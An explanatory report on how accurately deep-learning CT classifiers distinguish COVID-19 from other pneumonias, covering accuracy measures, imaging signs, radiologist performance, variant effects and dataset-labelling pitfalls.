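# Deep-learning CT classifiers for COVID-19 versus other pneumonias: reported accuracy and how it holds up

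## The diagnostic question and the measures of accuracy

A deep-learning CT classifier for COVID-19 is a program that uses a chest computed tomography (CT) scan to score how likely a patient is to have COVID-19 pneumonia. The program is a neural network, a long chain of calculations with millions of numbers that are adjusted using example scans with known diagnoses. Research groups and companies built many such classifiers from early 2020 on. This report covers the harder version of their task, separating COVID-19 pneumonia from pneumonia with another cause. *Performance of AI Approaches for COVID-19 Diagnosis Using Chest CT Scans* (Jaiswal, Fervers and colleagues, 2025) describes retraining three published networks for this task and testing them on 600 new scans. The networks classified 74 to 77 percent correctly, whereas the first reports of the same designs had given figures above 90 percent.

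A CT scanner turns an X-ray source around the patient, and a computer works out how strongly each small block of tissue weakens the beam. The result is a stack of cross-sectional images, or slices, running from the top of the lungs to the bottom. The brightness of each point is a number in Hounsfield units (HU), a scale that puts water at 0 and air at −1,000:

HU = 1,000 × (μ − μ_water) / (μ_water − μ_air)

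Here μ is the tissue's attenuation coefficient, the rate at which it weakens X-rays. Healthy lung is mostly air and lies around −900 to −700. Muscle and blood lie a little above 0, and dense bone can exceed 1,000.

Pneumonia is an inflammation of the lung, usually caused by a viral, bacterial or fungal infection. Fluid and cells replace air in the air sacs and their walls, which raises the Hounsfield values and turns dark lung grey or white on the scan. The change ranges from a faint haze (ground-glass opacity) to a solid patch. The scan shows where air has been lost and how much, but the organism is too small to see, so a human or machine reader has to infer it from the pattern. Some people with SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, never develop pneumonia, and their scans may show no sign of the infection.

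### Why hospitals looked to CT

The standard laboratory test, RT-PCR (reverse-transcription polymerase chain reaction), copies viral genetic material from a swab until a machine can detect it. In early 2020, Hubei, the Chinese province around Wuhan, had a chronic shortage of test kits, and Sixth Tone, a Chinese news site, also reported a high rate of false negatives. The number of tests a laboratory can run each day limits how many cases it can confirm (HKU School of Public Health, *Revisions in the case definitions in mainland China*, 2020). From 4 February, the national case definition let doctors in Hubei confirm a case without a virus test if chest imaging showed pneumonia and blood tests pointed to a viral cause.

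The province soon added these patients to its totals. The World Health Organization (WHO) *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020) of 13 February then recorded 14,840 new cases from Hubei overnight, 13,332 of them clinically diagnosed. Some of those patients had fallen ill days or weeks earlier but could only now be counted. China withdrew the clinically diagnosed category on 19 February.

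Hospitals in northern Italy used CT to sort patients while they waited for RT-PCR results, according to *Artificial intelligence in respiratory pandemics* (Straub, Estrada Lobato et al., 2024). *The Role of Chest Imaging in Patient Management during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Rubin, Ryerson et al., 2020), a consensus statement of the Fleischner Society, an international association of chest specialists, reports that a result took between 6 and more than 48 hours at the start of April 2020. It also cites early reports from Wuhan suggesting that the test caught only 37 to 71 percent of cases.

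A series of 1,014 patients in Wuhan made CT look promising. *The sensitivity and specificity of chest CT in the diagnosis of COVID-19* reports that scans showed signs of the disease in 97 percent of patients with a positive RT-PCR test and 75 percent of those with a negative one. How concerning the second figure is depends on how reliable RT-PCR was. If it missed many infections, some of the RT-PCR-negative patients with signs on CT did have COVID-19, and the rest had another condition that looked like it. The series alone is not enough to determine how many patients were in each group.

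### The advice, and what is left of the need

The Fleischner Society's panel gave CT a limited role in diagnosis. It advised against routine imaging for people without symptoms, and for mild cases unless the patient was at risk of getting worse. It favoured imaging for moderate or severe illness whatever the test result, mostly to assess the lungs and look for other explanations. It accepted typical imaging findings as a presumptive diagnosis of COVID-19 only when a hospital was overwhelmed, community spread was wide, and rapid tests were unavailable or negative. Rubin and colleagues acknowledged that this went further than other published advice. The recommendation was based on the experience of panel members who had worked under those conditions, because published evidence was scant.

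WHO's *Use of chest imaging in COVID-19* (June 2020) takes a similar position. It suggests not using chest imaging for diagnosis where RT-PCR results arrive in time. It suggests imaging, alongside clinical and laboratory data, if RT-PCR is unavailable, results are late, or a first test is negative but the doctor still strongly suspects COVID-19. Its reviewers found 19 studies of CT in patients with symptoms. In the median study, readers recognised 92 percent of the patients with COVID-19 but correctly ruled out the disease in only 56 percent of those without it. The reviewers had low certainty in these numbers and judged most of the imaging studies to be at high risk of bias.

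There were other reasons to limit the use of CT. A scan can look normal in the first two days of symptoms, so a clear CT does not rule out infection. Scanning also exposes the patient to radiation, and moving an infectious patient to the scanner puts staff and other patients at risk. Staff must then disinfect the room before using it again. Hefeda (2020), in *CT chest findings in patients infected with COVID-19*, still recommended CT in November as a screening tool for patients with symptoms, citing its cost, availability and speed. That recommendation is hard to reconcile with WHO's 56 percent specificity, because a test that flags nearly half of uninfected patients would put many of them in isolation wards unnecessarily.

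Radiologists could already see pneumonia on CT but were poor at identifying which kind it was, so a good classifier would have been useful.

Laboratory tests have since become widely accessible, and diagnosis now relies on them. In 2025, Jaiswal and colleagues described CT chiefly as a way to judge how severe the disease is and how much of the lung it affects. CT still has a few diagnostic uses. A scan done for another reason may show lung signs typical of COVID-19. The Fleischner panel recommended an RT-PCR test in such cases, so the scan only prompts the diagnosis. CT can also be used when a negative test result is in doubt, and *On the role of artificial intelligence in medical imaging of COVID-19* lists both uses among the tasks AI might help with. WHO's case for imaging when test results are delayed also still applies where laboratories are slow or far away.

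Straub and colleagues reviewed four outbreaks of respiratory disease since 2002 and found that doctors relied on imaging when tests were missing, scarce or insensitive. The first WHO case definition for SARS, in March 2003, included changes on chest X-rays. For MERS, a coronavirus disease that appeared in 2012, tests were available almost at once, cases were few, and imaging was not a key part of the definition. Scientists had sequenced the COVID-19 virus by 12 January 2020, but hospitals still ran short of tests. WHO's list of priority diseases includes "Disease X", which stands for an unknown pathogen, and Straub and colleagues want the channels for collecting scans and testing algorithms in place before it arrives. A classifier for a new disease needs scans of people who have it, which exist only once the outbreak has begun.

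### Different tasks under one name

"COVID-19 diagnosis from CT" can mean quite different things depending on the comparison group, the scans without COVID-19 that the classifier must distinguish from those with it.

If the comparison group consists of healthy people, the network only has to detect that the lungs are abnormal. It would then flag any pneumonia as COVID-19, and a test that includes no other pneumonias cannot reveal this. *Quantitative Evaluation of COVID-19 Pneumonia CT Using AI Analysis* makes this point about several early systems with high reported sensitivity, whose developers had left other pneumonias out.

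A mixed comparison group more closely resembles the range of people who have CT scans. In *Artificial intelligence for the detection of COVID-19 pneumonia on chest CT*, the control scans came from cancer care and emergency departments as well as from patients with suspected pneumonia. The difficulty of the task depends on the proportions in the mixture, which readers can't infer from the word "control". If few of the controls have pneumonia, distinguishing them from COVID-19 patients is nearly as easy as distinguishing healthy people.

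A comparison group made up only of other pneumonias removes the easy cases, because every scan is abnormal and the network has to distinguish one cause from another. A doctor faces the same task when a patient is plainly ill, the scan shows pneumonia and the RT-PCR result is late or doubtful. The patients WHO thought likely to benefit from imaging included those who needed admission in any case and had to be placed on either a COVID-19 ward or an ordinary one. Many studies use community-acquired pneumonia (CAP) as the comparison group, meaning pneumonia caught outside hospital and, in these papers, with a cause other than COVID-19.

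According to Jaiswal and colleagues, the three networks they retrained were originally developed for different versions of the task. DeCoVnet was developed to distinguish COVID-19 patients from healthy people, and AD3D-MIL to distinguish COVID-19 from a combined group of common pneumonia and scans without pneumonia. COVNet was developed to classify scans as COVID-19, CAP or no pneumonia. Ranking the three by their original scores therefore compares the tasks as much as the networks.

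### The measures

Suppose a classifier reads the scans of 200 invented patients, all with pneumonia, of whom 80 have COVID-19 and 120 have something else.

| | Patient has COVID-19 | Patient has other pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: COVID-19 | 72 | 30 | 102 |
| Classifier: not COVID-19 | 8 | 90 | 98 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

**Sensitivity** is the share of COVID-19 cases that the classifier labels as COVID-19, here 72 of 80, or 90 percent. **Specificity** is the share of cases without COVID-19 that it labels as not COVID-19, here 90 of 120, or 75 percent. **Accuracy** is the share of all cases that it labels correctly, here 162 of 200, or 81 percent. Accuracy is the easiest of the three to misread because it is an average of the other two, weighted by the shares of cases with and without COVID-19 in the sample. A program that labeled every case "not COVID-19" would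 have an accuracy of 60 percent (120 of 200) and a sensitivity of zero.

A doctor who has a result wants to know how likely it is to be correct. The **positive predictive value** is the share of positive results that are correct, here 72 of 102, or 71 percent. The **negative predictive value** is the share of negative results that are correct, here 90 of 98, or 92 percent. Both depend on how common COVID-19 is among the people scanned, so the values from a study don't automatically apply to a clinic.

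All these figures are calculated at a single cut-off. The network returns a score, say between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a scan is classified as COVID-19. A lower cut-off catches more of the true cases but raises more false alarms. The **AUC**, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all cut-offs. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity) at each cut-off. The area beneath it equals the chance that a random COVID-19 case scores higher than a random case without COVID-19, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means the scores separate the two groups perfectly.

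The invented table allows 80 × 120 = 9,600 such pairs. In 72 × 90 = 6,480 of them, the COVID-19 patient lies above the cut-off and the other patient below it, so the order is right. In 8 × 30 = 240 pairs it is wrong. In the remaining 2,880 pairs, both patients lie on the same side of the cut-off, and their order depends on their individual scores. The AUC could therefore be anything from 0.675 to 0.975. Because nobody can calculate an AUC from a sensitivity and a specificity, or the reverse, papers that report different measures are hard to compare. A high AUC also does not guarantee that the chosen cut-off is a good one. If all scores are lower at a new hospital, the ranking of patients may stay the same while sensitivity falls sharply.

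Any of these percentages would come out somewhat differently with another 200 patients. A **95 percent confidence interval** expresses that play of chance: if researchers repeated the study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true value. For a proportion p from n patients a simple approximation is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a classifier detects 90 percent of 80 patients with COVID-19, the 95 percent confidence interval for its sensitivity is about 83 to 97 percent. With 800 such patients, it would be 88 to 92 percent. The precision of sensitivity depends on the number of patients with COVID-19, and that of specificity on the number without it, so a large study can still estimate one of the two imprecisely. The interval accounts only for chance. If the study's patients differ from those the classifier will later be used on,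 the estimate may be wrong for the later patients, and adding more of the same patients will narrow the interval without correcting the error.

The makeup of the comparison group directly affects these measures. If healthy people replace 80 of the 120 patients with other pneumonia, and the classifier correctly labels all 80 as negative and performs as well as before on the remaining 40 patients, labeling 30 as negative, specificity becomes 92 percent (110 of 120). Accuracy rises from 81 to 91 percent, although the classifier is unchanged and still mistakes a quarter of other pneumonias for COVID-19.

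### Which patients the test uses

A network can fit the scans it learns from so closely that its score on them means very little. Developers therefore divide their data into training, validation and test sets. The network adjusts its internal numbers on the training scans until its answers match the labels. Developers use the validation scans to make choices such as when to stop training, which version to keep and where to put the cut-off. Because they pick whatever does best on those scans, the validation score tends to be too high. A fair figure needs test scans that played no part in either step. All of a patient's images also have to stay in the same set, because otherwise the network can score well by recognising the patient.

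In medicine, "validation" often means the final check, so readers may not be able to tell which sense is meant. Tejani and Klontzas (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, discourage the word for that reason. They ask authors to write "internal testing" for a test on a held-out part of the original data and "external testing" for a test on a completely separate dataset, such as another institution's. An internal test shows whether the network works on new patients from the same hospitals, with the same scanners, settings and referral habits. Only an external test, on patients from hospitals that supplied no training scans, can show whether it still works when those conditions change.

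Jaiswal and colleagues used all of these divisions. They split 991 scans from three Chinese centres into five parts and trained five times, each time on four parts with the fifth for validation (five-fold cross-validation). From each round they kept the version with the highest validation accuracy, and the five versions voted on the 600 test scans. Half of the test scans came from the same Chinese centres and half from three hospitals in Germany. The paper calls the whole test set "independent", and none of it was used for training or validation, but only the German half is an external test.

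## What COVID-19 and other pneumonias look like on CT

Radiologists describe pneumonia on CT by a few signs and where they appear in the lungs. *Chest CT Findings in Coronavirus Disease-19 (COVID-19)* (Bernheim, Mei and colleagues, 2020) defines ground-glass opacity as a haze through which the edges of vessels and airways remain visible, and consolidation as an opacity that hides those edges. According to Hefeda, the likely causes of the haze are fluid partly filling the air sacs, thickening of the tissue between them, and partial collapse of the sacs. Consolidation appears when the sacs fill up.

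Reticulation is a net of fine lines that appears when immune cells move into the septa, the thin walls that divide the lung into small units, and thicken them. When these lines appear together with ground glass, radiologists call the pattern "crazy paving". Vascular thickening means that vessels in or beside a lesion look too wide, probably because inflammation increases blood flow and damages the capillary walls. Between 24 and 82 percent of COVID-19 patients had it in the series that Hefeda collected, a range so wide that the people reading the scans may well have applied the term differently. A rarer sign, the reversed halo, is a patch of ground glass inside a ring of consolidation.

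In a meta-analysis of 13 studies, cited by Hefeda, COVID-19 affected both lungs in 82 percent of patients and was mostly in the periphery, the outer part of the lung, in 77 percent. The lower lobes were the most common site. Pleural effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall) occurred in only 2 to 5 percent of patients, and enlarged lymph nodes in 1 to 6 percent.

### How the scan changes over the illness

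| Stage | Approximate days since first symptoms | Usual appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0 to 3 | Normal, or one or a few ground-glass patches, often near the lung's surface |
| Progressive | 4 to 7 | Patches grow, merge and reach both lungs; crazy paving and consolidation become more common |
| Peak | 8 to 14 | Consolidation is most extensive; bands of denser tissue may appear |
| Absorption | 15 onward | Consolidation clears slowly, leaving ground glass and fibrous bands |

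The days are approximate because published schemes put the boundaries in different places. The review *Covid-19 imaging* puts them at about days 3, 7 and 14. In *The role of chest imaging in the diagnosis, management, and monitoring*, the early stage lasts until day 4 and the peak runs from day 9 to day 13. *Dynamic evolution of lung abnormalities evaluated by quantitative CT techniques*, which measured the density and volume of the lesions, merged the first two stages because the line between them was so vague.

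Bernheim and colleagues examined the first CT scans of 94 patients in China whose date of symptom onset was known. Of the 36 patients scanned within two days of onset, 20 (56 percent) had a normal CT. In that group, 28 percent had disease in both lungs, compared with 76 percent of those scanned on days 3 to 5 and 88 percent on days 6 to 12. The average extent of disease, on a scale from 0 to 20, rose from 1 to 4 to 6 across the three groups. None of the earliest scans showed crazy paving, but a fifth of the latest did. The groups are small and contain different people, so the figures do not show how the disease progressed in individual patients. *Evaluating clinical characteristics studies produced early in the Covid-19 pandemic* cites another series in which 21 percent of scans were normal on days 0 to 4.

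Early COVID-19 can be hard to tell from other pneumonias on CT because the scan may show only one or two hazy patches. The disease has not yet spread enough to show a distribution or produced the lines and bands that come later. HospiMedica's *Radiologists Accurately Differentiate Between COVID-19 and Other Atypical Pneumonias on Chest CT* (2021) reports on a study at Heidelberg University Hospital in which five radiologists sorted COVID-19 from other viral, fungal and atypical bacterial pneumonias. They rated 68 percent of the early COVID-19 scans correctly, 85 percent of the progressive ones, 89 percent of those at the peak and 71 percent of those in the late stage. The late-stage drop is perhaps because a healing lung looks much the same whatever injured it.

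### Other causes of the same signs

Bernheim and colleagues point out that this sequence is the lung's general response to acute injury, so it can occur without SARS-CoV-2. An infection or other insult first causes haze, which may merge into consolidation. The damage then organises into lines, often near the periphery.

*Diagnostic performance of chest CT in differentiating COVID-19 from other causes* (Elmokadem, Bayoumi and colleagues, 2021) included 100 patients whose ground-glass opacity had a cause other than COVID-19. Thirty-six had another viral pneumonia, including 15 with influenza A. Eight had atypical bacterial pneumonia, and six had *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a fungal infection that mostly affects people with weakened immunity. The other 50 had non-infectious conditions, including pulmonary oedema (fluid leaking into the lung, often from heart failure), bleeding in the lung, drug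 reactions and several inflammatory diseases. A classifier whose only labels are "COVID-19" and "community-acquired pneumonia" cannot classify those 50 correctly.

In that study, readers understandably mistook a *Klebsiella* pneumonia for COVID-19 because its ground glass lay in the periphery. They made the same mistake with a lung injury from bleomycin, a cancer drug, and with an inflammatory disease that had produced a reversed halo. In other patients, the distribution of abnormalities distinguished the disease from COVID-19. A man with HIV and *Pneumocystis* had extensive haze in both lungs, but it largely spared the periphery, where COVID-19 tends to appear. A farmer with an allergic lung disease had small nodules at the centres of the lung's lobules, which are uncommon in COVID-19.

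Bacteria can also infect a lung that already has COVID-19 pneumonia. Elmokadem and colleagues show the scan of a 67-year-old woman in intensive care with COVID-19 and a secondary *Staphylococcus aureus* infection. She had consolidation in both lungs with only small areas of ground glass. The scan of a patient with staphylococcal pneumonia alone looked much the same, but with larger opacities. COVID-19 by itself also produces consolidation at its peak, so consolidation does not prove that a patient has a bacterial infection. Hefeda mentions enlarged lymph nodes as a possible hint of bacterial infection, but also cites a series in which 66 percent of intensive-care patients with COVID-19 had them. *COVID-19*, a brief update for radiologists, lists bacterial infection, lung abscess and pus around the lung among the complications for which doctors use CT. An abscess has a distinctive shape, unlike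 a plain patch of new consolidation. A classifier that sorts scans into either COVID-19 or other pneumonia has no category for a patient with both.

### How much each sign is worth

*Performance of radiologists in differentiating COVID-19 from viral pneumonia on chest CT* (Bai, Hsieh and colleagues, March 2020) was, as far as they knew, the first study to compare the two directly. They compared 219 patients with COVID-19 and an abnormal CT, from seven hospitals in Hunan, China, with 205 patients who had another viral pneumonia, from one hospital in Rhode Island. Two Chinese radiologists recorded the CT signs together, and a senior colleague settled disagreements.

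A likelihood ratio turns such frequencies into a measure of evidence. For a sign that is present it is

LR = share of COVID-19 patients with the sign / share of other patients with the sign

and for an absent sign the two shares are of patients without it. Multiplying the odds of COVID-19 before the scan by the ratio gives the odds afterwards. The percentages below are those of Bai and colleagues, and the ratios follow from them.

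| Sign | COVID-19 | Other viral pneumonia | LR if present | LR if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peripheral distribution | 80% | 57% | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Ground-glass opacity | 91% | 68% | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Fine reticulation | 56% | 22% | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Vascular thickening | 59% | 22% | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Pleural effusion | 4% | 39% | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Enlarged lymph nodes | 3% | 10% | 0.3 | 1.1 |

Suppose 40 percent of the pneumonia patients at a hospital have COVID-19. Ground glass on a patient's CT raises the probability of COVID-19 only to 47 percent, because most of the other patients have it too. Its absence is more informative and lowers the probability to 16 percent. Vascular thickening raises the probability to 64 percent. A pleural effusion, which is uncommon in COVID-19, causes the largest shift in the table, lowering the probability to below 7 percent.

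It is tempting to multiply the first four ratios. The product is about 13, which would take the same patient from 40 to 90 percent. But that calculation is valid only if the signs are independent within each disease, meaning that among COVID-19 patients, say, those with ground glass are no more likely than the rest to have thick vessels. For two signs A and B the correct rule is

LR(A and B) = LR(A) × LR(B, among patients who have A)

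and the second factor can be far from the ratio in the table. Consolidation hides vessels, so a reader mostly sees thickened ones within or next to ground glass. If thickened vessels occurred only in scans with ground glass, finding both signs would be the same event as finding thickened vessels, and the combined ratio would be 2.7. Multiplication would give 3.6, which counts part of the evidence twice. Reticulation and ground glass overlap in the same way, as crazy paving. The stage of illness links the signs as well, since several of them become more common as the disease spreads.

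A statistical model fitted to all the signs at once can account for these overlaps. In the Heidelberg study's model, the strongest predictors of COVID-19 were bands and curved lines just under the lung's surface, along with enlarged vessels. Thickened airway walls and small nodules at the centres of the lung's lobules indicated that COVID-19 was less likely.

The ratios also vary from one set of patients to another. Among Elmokadem and colleagues' patients, 36 percent of those with COVID-19 and 17 percent of the rest had vascular thickening, a ratio of 2.1, and effusion was again much rarer in COVID-19. Disease in both lungs hardly helped to distinguish COVID-19, since 85 percent of the COVID-19 patients and 81 percent of the others had it.

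Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A COVID-19 risk score combining chest CT radiomics and clinical characteristics*, found nearly the opposite of Bai's pattern. They recorded vascular thickening in 16 percent of 108 COVID-19 patients and 51 percent of 77 patients with other viral pneumonias, and fine reticulation in 10 percent and 51 percent of the same groups. Their comparison group looks unusual, because their table lists disease in both lungs in only 2 of the 77 patients. The table may contain errors, since three of their example images of other viral pneumonias show disease in both lungs. Even so, Bai's ratios can't be assumed to hold at a new hospital. All of Bai's COVID-19 patients came from Hunan and all the others from Rhode Island, so the two groups may have differed in severity, timing or scanning as well as in virus.

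### How well radiologists do without help

Readers do not add up signs one by one, so their accuracy has to come from tests on real scans.

| Study | Comparison group | Readers | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, all 424 scans | Other viral pneumonia | 3 | 72–94% | 24–94% |
| Bai and colleagues, 58 of those scans | Other viral pneumonia | 7 | 67–97% | 7–100% |
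| Elmokadem and colleagues | Ground glass from any other cause | 3 | 76–90% | 45–67% |
| Elmokadem and colleagues, viral cases only | Other viral pneumonia | 3 | 76–90% | 31–61% |
| Heidelberg study, from HospiMedica | Viral, fungal and atypical bacterial pneumonia | 5 | 79% | 90% |
| Chen and colleagues | Other viral pneumonia | 130 | 23–29% | 39–56% |

Bai and colleagues had seven radiologists read CT scans without any clinical information. Three Chinese radiologists read all 424 scans and classified 83, 80 and 60 percent correctly. The third called most scans COVID-19, with 94 percent sensitivity and 24 percent specificity. Four American radiologists read only a sample of 58 patients of similar age and classified 83 to 97 percent correctly. In their March 2020 manuscript, Bai and colleagues concluded that radiologists had high specificity and moderate sensitivity, although one of the seven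 had a specificity of 7 percent on the 58-patient sample. *Performance of Radiologists in Differentiating COVID-19 from Non-COVID-19 Viral Pneumonia* (2020), the version published in August, changed this to "moderate to high accuracy", which fits the results better. The radiologists made errors when COVID-19 was subtle (probably because it was early) or looked atypical, and when another virus produced the picture typical of COVID-19.

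Elmokadem and colleagues gave readers a harder test. They found comparison patients by searching old CT reports for ground-glass opacities, so all of them had the main sign of COVID-19, whereas about a third of Bai's comparison patients did not. Specificity fell to between 45 and 67 percent, and to between 31 and 61 percent when the comparison included only patients with other viruses. The second range is imprecise because there were only 36 such patients. The instructions may also have lowered specificity. Readers followed a scheme from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that sorts scans into typical, indeterminate, atypical and negative for pneumonia. They had to call every typical scan COVID-19, so an influenza scan with a typical pattern was automatically a false positive.

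Strangely, the radiologists studied by Chen and colleagues did worse than guessing. Their sensitivity and specificity added up to 85 percent for the 40 from Hubei and 62 percent for the 90 from elsewhere, while guessing gives a sum of about 100 percent. They spent about three seconds on each image. They may have looked for the signs of COVID-19 they had learned, several of which were more common in the other pneumonias in this dataset, but the results cannot confirm that. The study is poor evidence of what radiologists can do with a whole scan and time to read it.

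Radiologists introduced CO-RADS, the COVID-19 Reporting and Data System, to make their readings more consistent. It grades suspicion of COVID-19 pneumonia from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), as *Diagnostic Performance in Differentiating COVID-19 from Other Viral Pneumonias on CT Imaging* explains. The scale makes reports comparable but cannot separate diseases that look the same on CT. In *CT radiomics facilitates more accurate diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia*, two trained radiologists used it to tell COVID-19 from other viral pneumonias and had AUCs of 0.69 and 0.82. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.53.

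Radiologists also recognise some diseases better than others. The three experts in *COVID-19 Pandemic and Upcoming Influenza Season*, who had to tell COVID-19 from influenza, correctly classified 79 to 82 percent of COVID-19 cases but only 50 to 60 percent of influenza cases. In *Quantitative Evaluation of COVID-19 Pneumonia CT Using AI Analysis*, a radiologist identified 81 percent of COVID-19 pneumonias, 75 percent of bacterial ones and 32 percent of fungal ones. Specificity therefore also depends on which diseases make up the "other pneumonia" group.

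### Vaccination and later variants

The COVID-19 scans in Bai's and Elmokadem's studies date from the first half of 2020, before vaccines and before the Delta and Omicron variants. Han, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Clinical and CT Findings in Patients with SARS-CoV-2*, compared 503 patients admitted to one Wuhan hospital in three waves. CT was abnormal in 96 percent of patients with the original strain and 44 percent of those with Omicron. The figure for Delta is 81 percent in the abstract but 67 percent in the results section. Indeterminate CT appearances rose from 1 percent with the original strain to 18 percent with Omicron, and atypical appearances rose from 2 to 16 percent. The later patients were younger and had fewer underlying diseases, and many had been vaccinated, so the virus accounts for only part of the change.

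*Chest CT Findings in Hospitalized Patients with SARS-CoV-2* (2023) comes closer to isolating the variant's effect, because its 88 Delta and 88 Omicron patients had disease of similar severity. The typical peripheral ground glass in both lungs appeared in 57 percent of the Delta group and 32 percent of the Omicron group. Among patients with pneumonia, the disease followed the airways and vessels in 7 percent with Delta and 38 percent with Omicron. Hefeda described that distribution in 2020 as rare and atypical for COVID-19.

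Vaccination had a separate effect. *Impact of Vaccination and the Omicron Variant on COVID-19-related Chest CT Findings* (2023) covers 3,876 infected patients from 93 emergency departments and adjusts for variant and vaccination together. The odds of a typical CT with Omicron were 0.46 times those with Delta. The odds after two doses were 0.32 times those with no vaccination, and after three doses 0.20 times. If 60 percent of unvaccinated patients had a typical scan, about 23 percent of similar patients with three doses would have one. Some earlier vaccine studies could not separate the effects of vaccination and variant, and *Pulmonary computed tomographic manifestations of COVID-19 in vaccinated and non-vaccinated patients* criticises several of them for ignoring variant and stage of infection.

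COVID-19 still affects the lungs. *Novel method for the identification of circulating SARS-CoV-2 variants*, published in November 2025, found abnormalities in both lungs in 64 percent of patients with the variant JN.1.18.2 and 46 percent of those with other recent variants. But a classifier trained on scans from early 2020 learned a pattern that many later patients do not have.

### Whether the overlap limits every reader

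If two diseases can produce the same scan, no reader can reliably tell which one produced it. The open question is how often that happens. The best possible reader would use the likelihood ratio of the whole scan:

LR(scan) = probability of this scan in COVID-19 / probability of this scan in other pneumonia

A list of signs can leave out information that is in the scan. Two patients who both have peripheral ground glass may still differ in the texture of the haze or the exact shape of its edge. A network works from the Hounsfield values themselves, so the overlap in Bai's table does not limit how accurate it can be. However, the table gives no reason to think that useful hidden differences exist.

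In Elmokadem's study, one radiologist had a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 67 percent, while another had 76 and 45 percent on the same scans. The second was worse on both measures, so a different cut-off can't explain the gap. The scans held information that the second radiologist failed to use. Even the best radiologist's score is only a lower bound on the accuracy the scans allow, and a network might well exceed it.

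Several studies suggest that software can distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonias on CT. In radiomics, software measures the brightness, shape and texture of a lesion and feeds the numbers to a statistical model. *Radiomics Is Effective for Distinguishing Coronavirus Disease 2019 Pneumonia* reports an AUC of 0.91 against influenza. In the CO-RADS comparison, a model had an AUC of 0.93 and the two radiologists had 0.69 and 0.82, but the model also used clinical data, which CO-RADS does not. Chen's model had an AUC of 0.79 from image features alone, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 0.93. Adding two blood measurements and the number of lesions raised the AUC to 0.92. Radiologists can count lesions themselves, and 82 of the 108 COVID-19 patients had five or more, compared with none of the 77 others. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Radiology* cites a second study by Bai's group,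 in which a neural network classified 96 percent of scans correctly, compared with 85 percent for unaided radiologists.

I expect any such advantage to be smallest in early disease, when there may be only a few millilitres of hazy lung to analyse.

A higher score than a radiologist's also doesn't show that a network has found a difference between the diseases, because texture and brightness depend on the scanner and its settings as well as on the lung. In Bai's first study, the COVID-19 scans came from Hunan and the others from Rhode Island, so a network trained on those 424 scans could classify every one correctly by learning to recognize where it was taken.

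## Collecting and labelling the scans

A neural network learns whatever separates the labelled groups in its training scans, even if that difference has nothing to do with the lungs. The people who assemble the scans therefore determine much of what it learns when they decide who counts as a COVID-19 patient, who goes into the comparison group, where and when each group's scans come from, which patients to hold back for testing, and who assigns the labels.

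### Who counts as a COVID-19 case

In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) found that 23 of the 32 papers they examined that used private data defined COVID-19 by a positive RT-PCR or antibody test. Gunraj, Wang and Wong (2020) point out in *COVIDNet-CT* that RT-PCR misses some infections, and that how many it misses depends on how staff take the sample and how long the patient has been ill. Infected patients who test negative are either left out of the study or put in the comparison group.

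If a dataset leaves out COVID-19 patients whom RT-PCR missed, the network can't be trained on their scans. *Deep learning representations to support COVID-19 diagnosis on CT slices*, which used scans from São Paulo, warns that such a model may become biased towards the cases RT-PCR already detects. That would be a problem for a tool meant to help when a negative test is in doubt. A study in which every COVID-19 patient had a positive RT-PCR also can't measure sensitivity in patients the test missed.

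If they end up in the comparison group, they distort the measured specificity. Suppose a share e of the comparison patients really have COVID-19 and the classifier detects them as often as it detects other cases. Then

measured specificity = (1 − e) × specificity + e × (1 − sensitivity)

If a tenth of the comparison group actually has COVID-19, a classifier with 90 percent sensitivity and 75 percent specificity will have a measured specificity of 68.5 percent. Even a perfect classifier would appear to have a specificity of only 90 percent. Readers should look for how many negative tests each comparison patient had and the time between swab and scan. The Cancer Imaging Archive's public collection *CT Images in COVID-19* includes only patients whose positive sample was taken within a day of their first CT. Roberts and colleagues found that most papers did not document this interval.

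A different problem arises when the CT itself helped to establish the diagnosis, as it did for Hubei's clinically diagnosed cases in February 2020. A dataset from Hubei in that month, if described only as "confirmed cases", may include patients whom doctors diagnosed partly because their scans looked like COVID-19. A network that recognises the typical pattern will score well on these patients because the same pattern helped determine their labels.

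Selecting patients by their scans also inflates sensitivity. Yan (2020), in *COVID-19 and common pneumonia chest CT dataset*, released 416 scans from 206 RT-PCR-positive patients and kept only scans with abnormal findings. That is reasonable for studying how two pneumonias differ, but it leaves out infected people with a normal CT. If a fifth of COVID-19 patients have normal scans, and a classifier misses all of them but catches 90 percent of the rest, its sensitivity among all infected patients is 72 percent. Developers should state in their exclusion criteria whether they removed normal scans.

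### Who goes into the comparison group

Doctors often treat pneumonia successfully without ever finding the organism, so a group labelled "community-acquired pneumonia" can contain an unknown mix of infections. Roberts and colleagues note that researchers commonly diagnosed other pneumonias from the images alone. If those patients were scanned in 2020, some may have had undetected COVID-19. Researchers also can't measure how well the classifier handles each organism when they don't know which patients had which one.

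Restricting the group to patients with an identified pathogen may select for unusually sick patients, because doctors test more thoroughly when a patient is very ill, has a weak immune system or fails to respond to treatment.

The mix of organisms can shift specificity considerably. A hypothetical classifier that correctly rules out COVID-19 in 90 percent of bacterial pneumonias and 60 percent of viral ones would have a specificity of 76 percent if viruses cause 48 percent of the comparison cases, and 86 percent if they cause 15 percent. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020) reported those two viral proportions for their main dataset and their international test group in *Clinically Applicable AI System for Accurate Diagnosis, Quantitative Measurements and Prognosis*.

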